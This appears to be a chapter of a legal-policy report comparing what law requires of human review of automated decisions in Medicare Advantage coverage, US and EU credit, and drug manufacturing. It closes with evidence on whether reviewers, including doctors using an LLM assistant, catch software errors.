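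The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the nH Predict algorithm, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions and describes it as a guide that helps families and care providers plan.

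In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, holding that the federal Medicare statute displaced them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's own plan documents had told members that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without interpreting the Medicare rules. The ruling came before trial, at a stage when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so it is not a finding that software denied anyone care. Since then the court has made UnitedHealth hand over internal information.

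Humana, another large insurer, used the same tool and faces a class action on nearly identical facts. Both suits, and a separate one over Cigna's rapid sign-offs, were still pending at the end of September 2026. No court has yet found that any of these insurers unlawfully used software in place of a reviewer.

Separately from the complaint, the news site STAT reported in 2023 that internal naviHealth documents set a target for that year of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days nH Predict projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor advised. If that is accurate, reviewers had a strong reason to follow the prediction even when they disagreed with it, which could make a capable clinician's review a formality.

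In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealth's plans had refused 10.9 per cent of prior authorisation requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. For nursing facilities alone, the refusal rate rose from 1.4 per cent in 2019 to 12.6 per cent in 2022. These figures came from the company's own records, and the increase coincided with its efforts to automate reviews. They do not show how much of the increase the software caused, since a company can also refuse more care by telling its staff to be stricter. They also predate the 2024 rules, so they do not show whether plans now comply.

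### What an overturn rate measures

The most quoted claim about nH Predict, that it has a "90 per cent error rate", comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials patients appealed were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody outside the company would know whether the other 9,980 denials were right.

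The same problem appears on a larger scale in the figures for all Medicare Advantage plans. In 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million of the nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests they decided, or about 6 per cent. Members appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, according to figures Potter cites.

At an appeal rate of 12 per cent and a success rate of 80 per cent, members appealed about 384,000 denials and won about 307,000 of those appeals, or 9.6 per cent of all denials. The share of all denials that would be reversed on appeal is therefore 9.6 per cent if every unchallenged denial was correct, and 97.6 per cent if every unchallenged denial was wrong. The appeal figures alone cannot narrow that range.

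The 80 per cent figure can serve as an error rate for all denials only if people who appeal are typical of those who do not, and they probably are not. Doctors with strong cases have more reason to do the paperwork, which would make appealed denials more likely than average to be wrong. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or isolated to appeal, and others may not know that they can.

A successful appeal also does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have left a scan out of the original request and sent it with the appeal, in which case the plan was right to refuse on the papers it had. The count also includes partial reversals. Conversely, a reviewer can uphold a bad denial on appeal.

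A better method is to have independent experts review a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The 2022 report found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases the insurer had applied criteria that Medicare does not have, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. CMS restricted this practice in its 2023 rules.

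Thirteen per cent is far below the 80 per cent success rate on appeal, but if the same share of the 3.2 million denials in 2023 had been wrong, plans would have refused about 416,000 requests that met Medicare's rules. The sample is old, however, and it did not separate refusals that began with software from those that began with a person. The figures that plans must now publish cover approvals, denials and appeals, but not the accuracy of denials that nobody challenged.

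## What does credit law require when a model refuses an applicant?

US federal law lets a lender use a model to refuse a loan without human review. The lender must give accurate reasons, but the applicant cannot demand that a person review the refusal. A Medicare Advantage plan that used a model to refuse nursing care without human review would break the law. From 1 January 2027, Colorado and, to a lesser extent, California will give some refused applicants access to a human reviewer.

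### The statement of reasons

Section 1002.9 of the CFPB's Regulation B lets a lender either state its reasons in the refusal notice or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. If she asks within 60 days, the lender must answer within 30. It is not enough for the lender to say that she did not meet its internal standards or that her score was too low.

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the section, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name a factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against her. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that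 she had lived there too briefly.

The duty also covers existing customers, unless the lender makes the same change to all or nearly all accounts of the same class. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the whole notice orally. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

Neither the section nor its commentary mentions a human reviewer, and the commentary treats full automation as ordinary. When a system automatically refuses an applicant because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy or a bad debt with the same lender, the commentary requires the lender to disclose that fact.

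Section 1002.6 is the closest Regulation B comes to a right to be heard. If the applicant asks, a lender that considers credit history must also consider information suggesting that the history misrepresents her creditworthiness. This helps someone who knows about a problem when she applies, but it is harder to use after a refusal. The lender could also have software consider the information.

### The separate notice about outside information

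A refused applicant often receives a second set of disclosures under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates companies that compile files on consumers and businesses that use them. The Act applies if the lender relied even partly on information from outside its own records and the application, most often a credit report. The lender must identify the company that supplied the report. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant.

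Those key factors are the reasons for the score, while ECOA requires the reasons for the refusal. A lender might refuse an applicant with an excellent score because his income is too low for the loan. High card balances may have kept his score from being perfect, but they had nothing to do with the refusal. The commentary therefore does not let a lender use the key factors as its statement of reasons. It is also not enough for the lender to tell an applicant that it consulted a credit report. If the lender refused her because the report showed overdue debts, the notice must give those debts as the reason.

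An applicant's rights can depend on how the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example. A lender that buys the history from a reporting company must name that company. If the lender instead reads the rent payments from bank statements that the applicant uploaded, the FCRA notice would not cover that information because it came from her.

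The FCRA also lets a refused applicant get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days, and dispute any errors in it. The reporting company generally has 30 days to investigate. Even if it corrects the file, the lender does not have to reopen her application.

### One refusal, decided three ways

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a finance company for a loan to buy a used car. The company's scorecard awards points for five factors and passes anyone with at least 180. She scores 160 and is refused. The commentary contains the rules for explaining the refusal.

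| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 52 | 75 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Debt relative to income | 45 | 48 | 50 |
| Age of the car | 20 | 30 | 31 |
| Length of residence | 30 | 24 | 22 |
| Total | 160 | 184 | 210 |

If the scorecard alone decides, the company must take its reasons from these five factors. The commentary accepts two ways of choosing among them. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and she falls furthest behind them on time in her job (15 points) and the age of the car (10 points). The other compares her with all applicants, and she falls furthest behind them on payment history (25 points) and time in her job (17 points). The commentary also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results.

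A company that gives two reasons could therefore cite her job and her car, or her payment history and her job, depending on which method it uses, and either notice would comply. If it gave four reasons, both methods would produce the same four in a different order.

If the company has no scorecard and a loan officer decides, this is a judgmental system under the commentary, and the reasons must relate to what the officer actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If he refuses because her payslips show that her contract ends in the spring, the notice must give that reason. It cannot mention the age of the car unless he considered it.

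Many lenders combine the two, and then the reasons come from the part that the applicant failed:

- If she fails the scorecard and the company refuses her on that basis, the reasons are scored factors.
- If the pass mark were 150, she would pass. An officer who then refused her over the temporary contract would have to give his own reasons, even if the scorecard had also considered her employment.
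- If the company sends everyone between 150 and 190 to an officer, she falls in this "gray band". If he refuses her, the notice must draw on both the scorecard and his assessment.

A lender that adds a human reviewer changes what it has to disclose. This makes token review slightly harder, though nobody designed the rule for that purpose. An officer who refuses everyone in the gray band without opening a file has made no assessment that the refusal notice could describe. If the lender supplies plausible reasons anyway, those reasons are inaccurate, and giving them is a violation even if every refusal was sensible.

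The commentary does not cover an officer who reviews applicants with failing scores to see whether any should be approved anyway. If he glances at the woman's file and leaves the refusal in place, the scored factors presumably remain the principal reasons. If he would have approved her if not for the temporary contract, the contract is arguably a principal reason too.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

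Finding the reasons for a refusal is much harder with a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of inputs than with a scorecard that assigns points to five factors. The CFPB addressed such models in two circulars. In the earlier one, Circular 2022-03, the CFPB rejected the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new", as CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) quoted it.

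Circular 2023-03, which CFPB (2024) reprinted in the Federal Register, dealt with the agency's sample refusal notices. These contain a checklist of common reasons, and a lender with an unusual model might be tempted to tick the nearest one. The circular said that this was unlawful if the reason was not the real one, and it gave examples of reasons that were probably too vague:

- If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not do, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts income.
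- If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably not do either. The lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

The shopping example had a precedent in a 2008 complaint, in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited people's credit lines partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

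In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 documents, including both circulars. In its Federal Register notice, the agency gave general reasons, such as a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It did not identify an error in either circular.

Much of Circular 2023-03 restated rules that are still in force. The commentary requires a lender to disclose the factors it actually scored, even if they seem odd. Under Regulation B's notes on the CFPB sample forms, ticking the closest item on the list is not enough if the lender did not use that factor.

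The circular's withdrawal matters most for how specific a reason must be. In 2026 a lender that gives "purchasing history" as its reason can argue that it named a factor its model scored. The commentary gives this argument some support, because it accepts "length of residence" without further explanation. An applicant could reply, as the circular said, that "purchasing history" is so broad that it conceals the reason. A judge would have to decide whether that phrase is "specific".

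The April 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change the notice duty but eliminated the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a complaint filed in May, challenges the amendments. So does a suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

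These changes also affect how much the law relies on the notices to expose discrimination. The 2023 circular described them as a way to identify it, and PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A single notice cannot reveal that, because an applicant who reads "time in current job" does not know how many other people got the same reason, or who they were. The effects test let a court look at the overall pattern.

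### Colorado's right to a reviewer

For decisions made from 1 January 2027, Colorado will supplement the federal notice with a right to request human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending, employment, housing and several other fields. If software materially influences a decision against an applicant, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

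This right can apply even when a loan officer weighs the score alongside other evidence. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the outcome but, unlike under Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not have to decide the case alone.

The statute requires the reviewer to be trained, to have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and not to default to the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available, relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. For the woman with the used car, the primary evidence would presumably include her payslips and credit report, so a reviewer who looked only at the 160 points would not meet this requirement.

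Limiting human review to what is commercially reasonable could weaken the right considerably. In August the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed factors for judging commercial reasonableness. The final rules also spell out when a company can decline a request for review, and they cover decisions about existing loans, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

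Lenders say they have too little time to prepare. The American Financial Services Association, a trade body for lenders, argued that nobody can responsibly build a review function in a matter of weeks, because it needs qualified, trained reviewers with access to primary evidence, and systems to document their work (AFSA, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that such a promise does not bind future enforcement.

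Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the right, whereas applicants can sue lenders under ECOA. A company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The statute also lets a lender use its federal refusal notice to satisfy the state's disclosure rules if the notice contains everything Colorado requires, such as a plain description of the software's role.

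The Act replaced an earlier Colorado AI law that never took effect. The AI company xAI had challenged that law in court, and a federal judge paused its enforcement in April 2026, the National Law Review reports. The new Act dropped the algorithmic discrimination duties at the centre of the case.

California's rules start on the same day but apply to fewer decisions. They cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Without such a person, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. California's privacy statute also exempts personal information that lenders handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley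 Act, so these rules will probably reach only a small part of consumer lending.

### Europe requires a fuller explanation and a person

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, but the company resisted, citing trade secrets.

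The CJEU held that an applicant refused by a model can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation satisfies this duty, because most people could not understand either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. A company that objects to disclosure because of trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

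This goes well beyond the US commentary, which doesn't require a lender to explain how a factor affected the decision. The woman with the used car might learn in Ohio only that "time in current job" counted against her, while in Vienna she could expect to find out whether two more years in the job would have made a difference.

The US duty is also broader because it applies to every refusal, including one by a loan officer who used no software, and the lender must at least offer its reasons without being asked. In the EU, a person has to request this kind of explanation, and the Amsterdam appeal judges in the Uber and Ola cases limited it to solely automated decisions.

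In 2025 the Hamburg data protection commissioner fined a financial company EUR 492,000 for failing to explain credit card refusals adequately. The company's software had refused several customers with good credit ratings, who then asked why. The fine did not depend on a court ruling on whether the refusals were mistaken.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, adds a right to human intervention. It covers most consumer loans of up to EUR 100,000, excluding mortgages, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express a point of view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and its decision. A lender that refuses someone after such an assessment must also tell them about this right.

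The word "involves" makes this right easier to invoke than the one in Article 22. SCHUFA left unclear how much a loan officer must do, but that matters less here because the consumer can ask for a review even if an officer read the whole file, as long as software contributed to the assessment. However, the directive takes effect through national legislation and sets no minimum time for the review.

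### Can reasons do the work of review?

The best argument for relying on reasons is that the applicant knows things about herself that no reviewer at the lender can see. Suppose the late payments on the woman's credit report belong to someone else with a similar name. With a clean record she would have earned 75 points for payment history and passed with 185. A conscientious loan officer reading her file would have little reason to doubt late payments reported by a reputable company. The applicant would spot the error as soon as she learned that payment history was the problem.

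The 2023 circular described the notices as helping consumers to improve their credit or "rectify mistakes made by creditors". Congress had roughly this purpose in mind, and the circular cited a 1976 Senate report and a 1983 federal appeals court ruling to support it. Withdrawing the circular did not affect either of these. Software can also generate a statement of reasons for every refusal, whereas every human review takes someone's time.

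But the woman learns about her payment history only if the company chooses its reasons by comparing her with all applicants. If it compares her with those who barely passed and gives two reasons, they will be her job and her car. Both reasons are accurate, so she may conclude that the refusal was correct. She would learn from the FCRA notice that the company used a credit report and that she can get a free copy, but not that the report led to the refusal.

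Complex models make this worse because their factors interact. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a very new job or very high debts, and an applicant has both. A method that changes one fact at a time would find that neither matters, because the model would still refuse the applicant after either change. Another method might give both factors equal weight, and a third might pick whichever the model checked first. A lender can therefore choose a method in good faith and still mislead the applicant about what to fix. The CJEU's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result has the same problem unless the lender also tests changes in combination.

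The reasons given for a refusal also don't show whether a factor deserves less weight than the scorecard gives it. A scorecard might count a car's age against applicants because its designers relied on a few hundred unusual loans, even though the car's age barely predicts repayment. "Age of the car" would then be an accurate reason for a bad decision. Neither the applicant nor a loan officer reviewing her file could tell, because the file doesn't show whether other borrowers with old cars repaid. The lender would find the fault only by checking the scorecard's predictions against the repayment records of many borrowers.

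Reasons are therefore a good safeguard against wrong facts about the applicant, if the lender's method identifies the right fact, but they do little about a faulty model. They also depend on someone at the lender being willing to reconsider. A consumer covered by the EU directive can point out the mistaken late payments and have the lender reconsider. From January, someone in Colorado can ask for the same unless the lender shows that a review would be commercially unreasonable. Elsewhere in the United States, the woman would usually have to get her credit report corrected and apply again, and the car might be sold by then.

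## Where do the four standards agree, and where do they differ?

The table compares the four bodies of law on the five questions about a duty to review and on a sixth question, about enforcement. Entries marked "guidance" are not binding.

| | GDPR Article 22 and its UK successor | Drug manufacturing (CGMP) | Medicare Advantage | US credit (ECOA and Regulation B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Any competent person with the authority to decide (guidance) | The quality unit, whose members need suitable training | A licensed physician or other health professional with relevant expertise | Nobody has to |
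| What do they look at? | The individual case, including factors besides the output (guidance) | Procedures and specifications, then all production and control records for each batch | Coverage criteria, medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes | Not applicable |
| When? | Before the decision takes effect, or on request if the law permits a solely automated decision | Before the firm uses a procedure or releases a batch | Before a refusal on medical necessity, and again on appeal | Not applicable, though the lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant |
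| With what power? | To change the decision (guidance) | To approve or reject | Not stated for the first reviewer, but a new reviewer can reverse the refusal on appeal | Not applicable |
| What record? | Article 22 prescribes none, but a firm needs evidence about each disputed case | Batch and laboratory records, generally kept for a year after the batch expires | A specific reason for each denial | Specific and accurate reasons, which the applicant receives or can request |
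| Who enforces the duty? | Data protection authorities, which can impose fines, and individuals, who can sue | FDA, through inspections, warning letters, seizure, injunction or prosecution | CMS, and members, who can appeal | Federal agencies, and applicants, who can sue |

### What a firm has to prove

The GDPR requires a firm to prove that a person had real influence on the individual decision. CGMP requires proof of a recorded approval by the quality unit. The Medicare Advantage rules require proof of a clinician's review and of a decision based on the patient's own records. US credit law requires proof that the firm gave true reasons for its decision.

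In two of the four fields, a careful reviewer can still reach an unlawful result. Medicare's coverage criteria bind clinicians as well as software, so a physician who reads every note and then refuses care that meets the criteria breaks the rule. CMS applies this to hospital patients whose doctors order a stay in a nursing facility. If the patient meets Medicare's conditions for that facility, the plan may not refuse the stay or redirect the patient to a different setting. Similarly, a quality unit may not release a batch that fails its specifications, however thoroughly it read the records.

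Article 22 and the US notice rules do not test whether the result is sound. If a loan officer at a French bank studies a file for an hour and then turns down an excellent borrower, the bank has still complied with Article 22. A lender in Ohio may refuse someone for a foolish reason if it states that reason truthfully and does not discriminate unlawfully.

The laws also give firms opposite incentives about involving people. Article 22 encourages firms to add a reviewer, and a nominal one costs least. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, encouraging companies to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did.

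US credit law, by contrast, mildly discourages human review, because a loan officer's judgment can add reasons that the lender must identify and disclose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, gives other examples of organisations keeping people out of a process to avoid legal duties. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would raise expectations of a costly analysis of whether the copying was lawful. A drug maker gains nothing by adding or removing human review, since it always needs the quality unit's approval.

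When two companies share the work, the laws differ on whose reviewer counts. A drug company that hires a contractor to make its cream must still have its own quality unit approve or reject the product, and FDA told Purolea that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. A Medicare Advantage plan likewise remains responsible for any algorithm it uses. In the EU, the supplier of a score can count as the decision-maker under the SCHUFA judgment, so a diligent review by the bank's loan officer may not help the supplier comply.

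### Which outputs need a person every time

Per-item review is compulsory for these outputs:

- **Drug manufacturing:** the quality unit must approve every procedure and specification that affects the drug's quality, every lot of ingredients and every batch. A second person must review the original records of every laboratory test.
- **Medicare Advantage:** a clinician must review every full or partial refusal on medical necessity. Approvals need none, and neither do refusals on other grounds, such as a provider outside the plan's network.
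- **EU data protection:** a person must take a real part in every decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless consent, contractual necessity or an authorising law permits a solely automated one.
- **UK data protection:** since February 2026 the same duty has applied mainly to significant decisions that use sensitive data and do not meet the conditions in Article 22B.

US credit law has no entry on this list.

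In the other cases, review can wait until someone objects. For a permitted solely automated decision in the EU or the UK, that review is human intervention. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Grievances, Organization Determinations and Appeals*, a Medicare Advantage member can appeal to the plan, then to an independent reviewer, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a court.

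Section 211.198 (eCFR) also requires a drug maker's quality unit to review any complaint that a drug may have failed its specifications and decide whether to investigate. Because investigations extend to related batches, one customer's complaint about a separated cream can lead to checks on thousands of other tubes. A successful Medicare appeal, by contrast, changes the outcome for one member, and the plan does not have to reopen similar refusals.

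CGMP also requires firms to evaluate each product's quality standards at least once a year, using a representative number of batches along with complaints, recalls and investigations, to decide whether specifications or procedures need to change. This review can catch an error in a master record that no check on a single batch would reveal. The 2023 Medicare Advantage rules similarly provide for an annual review of the tools that plans use to manage care.

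### Four hundred approvals a day

Suppose an organisation employs one reviewer to approve what its software produces. She handles 400 outputs in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. Her screen shows a three-line summary written by the software, with buttons to approve or reject. She can reject any output, but she has not rejected one in 220 working days.

That makes 88,000 approvals in a row. If she noticed every error, we could be 95 per cent confident that the software makes less than one error in about 29,000 outputs. Few organisations could show an error rate close to that low. At the 13 per cent rate that the inspector general found in sampled Medicare Advantage denials, 52 of her 400 daily outputs would be wrong.

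She is probably missing errors, which are hard to spot in a summary from the system she is checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest form of human control, but one that becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises.

**Data protection.** If the outputs are loan refusals in France, they count as solely automated, because the reviewer, though she has authority, considers nothing besides the output, and the bank has no evidence that she influenced any decision. The bank therefore needs one of the exceptions. If it has one, her approvals are legally unnecessary, but someone better prepared must handle the refusals that applicants challenge. A British bank could lawfully let its software refuse most loans, but it would break the law if it withheld the safeguards in Article 22C because it thought her clicks counted as human involvement.

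The French bank would fare better under a literal reading of Article 22. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a "gate", a person without whose contribution the process produces no decision, from a "switch", a person who can step in while the process runs by itself. The bank's reviewer is a gate, since no decision is made until she clicks. Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, requires only that a human be present in the chain, so a perfunctory gate would satisfy it. Regulators and the Amsterdam appeal judges have required more. Mike, who analysed European rulings across several sectors, concludes that nominal review fails if reviewers lack authority to deviate from the output or criteria for interpreting it. The bank's reviewer has that authority, so the bank's weak point would be the criteria for interpreting the output.

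In drug manufacturing, the result depends on what the software produces. If it writes procedures and she approves them from three-line summaries, the practice fails under FDA's reading of Section 211.22(c) in the Purolea letter, because she cannot tell from a summary whether a procedure is accurate and complies with CGMP. The regulation does not specify how thorough approval must be, but that is little help to a company whose reviewer has not read the procedures. The case is clearer for laboratory results, because the second person must review the original record rather than a summary.

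The practice may pass if each output reports that a validated system found a mixing step within its limits, because Section 211.68 allows one person to check such equipment. Getting 88,000 results within the limits would be normal in a stable process. The company would still need evidence that the system detects bad readings, and its quality unit would still have to approve each batch.

**Medicare Advantage.** If the outputs are refusals of care, the practice fails even if the reviewer is a physician in the right specialty, for the same reason that clicking to confirm a predicted discharge date fails. If the reviewer lacks the right expertise, the plan also breaks the clinician rule. If the outputs are approvals, the practice passes, and the plan could remove the reviewer without breaking either rule.

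The plan's one reasonable argument about the refusals is that an accurate summary of the notes might be enough, because the regulation specifies what a decision must rest on but does not require the reviewer to read the original documents. But a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot know what it leaves out. If a therapist wrote that the patient cannot manage stairs and the software omitted that line, the reviewer would issue the refusal without considering a relevant clinical note, and no one would notice.

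If the outputs are loan refusals, the practice meets the credit standard in most US states, because the lender did not need a reviewer. However, the notices must not attribute a refusal to an individual assessment that the reviewer never made. From January 2027, applicants in Colorado can request a review, which she could not carry out because her screen shows none of the primary evidence.

### Why the standards diverge

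Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that lawmakers might want a human in the loop to do, and criticise lawmakers for rarely saying which they mean. Four of these jobs explain most of the differences between the standards: correcting errors, protecting dignity, giving reasons and bearing responsibility. Matching these jobs to the four fields involves some inference, since most rules serve more than one purpose.

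Human review in drug manufacturing and Medicare Advantage is mainly meant to correct errors, but the errors differ in kind. A drug maker wants every batch to be the same, so its reviewers look for departures from an approved record. A health plan has to allow for differences between patients. Crootof and colleagues call this situational correction. In their example, a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor should adjust the estimate for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them.

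Ziegler, in *AI-Generated Denials* (2026), a student note in the Columbia Law Review, explains why Medicare needs this kind of judgment. Neither Congress nor the health department has adopted a binding definition of medical necessity, and a precise one might not keep up with changes in medicine and also fit different patients. A clinician who reads the patient's notes can apply such an open standard. Checking a temperature against a limit doesn't require that discretion, which helps explain why CGMP lets validated equipment do some of the checking.

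Dignity matters most in European data protection law. Crootof and colleagues describe the concern that software reduces a person to a "data shadow", a set of records that stands in for them. Some European writers regard having a human in the loop as a fundamental right. Others disagree, including the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who called this view of dignity "neo-Luddite". The strong form of the dignity argument is that a human's presence alone makes a decision more respectful, while the weaker form is that the human has to do something for the person, such as consider their circumstances or hear their objection.

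The European rules fit the weaker form. The reviewer who handles 400 cases a day does not satisfy Article 22, so a human's presence is not enough. Error correction alone does not explain the rules either, because recruiters who read each application properly comply even if they reject the same people the software would have rejected. For most decisions, the UK's reform relies on hearing objections afterwards.

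Giving reasons lets people decide whether to accept a decision or contest it. Lawmakers may want a human to give those reasons because some models are too complex to explain and people may not accept a machine's explanation. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They also warn that a human who does not understand the software's reasons can only offer a rationalisation after the fact. US credit law avoids that problem by regulating the explanation directly.

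Responsibility is easiest to see in drug manufacturing, where the records identify who performed and who checked each significant step. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person can fairly bear responsibility if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Otherwise they may become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they could not control. The 400-a-day reviewer is in that position, since her managers chose her screen and her workload. FDA limits how far a company can pass blame down. It addressed the Purolea letter to the owner and held her responsible for the quality of the drugs.

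### Do they share a minimum?

The four standards do not all require a competent reviewer who can see the underlying facts and change the result. Under US credit law, even when a loan officer decides, neither the statute nor Regulation B requires the officer to be competent or to read the whole file. The officer may decide badly on little information, as long as the notice gives the officer's real reasons.

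The claim holds better for the other three, and only for outputs that need human review:

- **Competence** is the most secure element. It is binding in drug manufacturing and in Medicare Advantage, and comes from guidance under Article 22.
- **Access to the facts** is binding for Medicare refusals and for batch and laboratory records, but what counts as a fact varies. For a patient it means clinical notes. For the late employee in the UK regulator's example, the clocking-in system's own data are enough.
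- **Power to change the result** is explicit for a drug maker's quality unit and follows from guidance under Article 22. For a Medicare clinician it is only implied, although a review before the refusal goes out would be pointless if the clinician could not stop it.

Laws outside the four standards include much of the same list. Colorado's statute contains all three elements. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with sufficient authority, and a human must be able to override the system.

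A reviewer needs access to the facts to have some basis for disagreeing. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could in principle reach the same judgment without the system. Someone who reads the therapist's notes could, but someone who reads only the software's summary could not, so they cannot provide an independent check.

Reviewers need enough time as well as competence, access and power. Suppose the 400-a-day reviewer gets the right licence and can open every patient's full file, but her workload stays the same. She now has all three elements, but 72 seconds is too short to read a file. If a proper reading takes six minutes, she can manage 80 a day, and the organisation needs five reviewers. Crootof and colleagues rightly include time in their test of responsibility. None of the four bodies of law sets a minimum time per case. The nearest binding rule requires drug makers to employ an adequate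 number of qualified people.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) groups the influences on a reviewer under the system's technical design, the individual and the environment. The proposed minimum covers the individual and part of the design, but not working conditions such as whether an employer disciplines staff for disagreeing with the software. It also does not ensure that reviewers use their powers, which Uber could not prove in Amsterdam.

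A company operating in several of these fields could adopt competence, access, power and time as its standard for every important decision. That would probably satisfy most of the review duties if the company also kept records. It would not be enough for US credit law, because a lender can give an applicant an expert, unhurried review and still break the law by sending her the wrong reasons for its decision.

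## Does human review catch errors?

A reviewer can have the competence, access, power and time that the rules require and still miss the software's mistakes. Researchers study this by showing people a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and counting how often they follow the incorrect ones. Most medical trials report whether software makes doctors more accurate, but laws on human review are based on the assumption that a person makes the software's results more accurate. The same trial can find one effect without the other.

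### Doctors and wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the guideline and textbook passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own.

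The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent working alone to 82.6 per cent with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The study also shows how well the doctors reviewed CORA's answers. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those, so they stopped about a third of its errors. But they finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. As a result, 608 answers were correct after their review, compared with 644 if they had accepted everything CORA produced.

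Doctors were much more likely to resist a wrong answer when none of its citations seemed to support it. In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage that discusses the right disease and drug without establishing the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verified.

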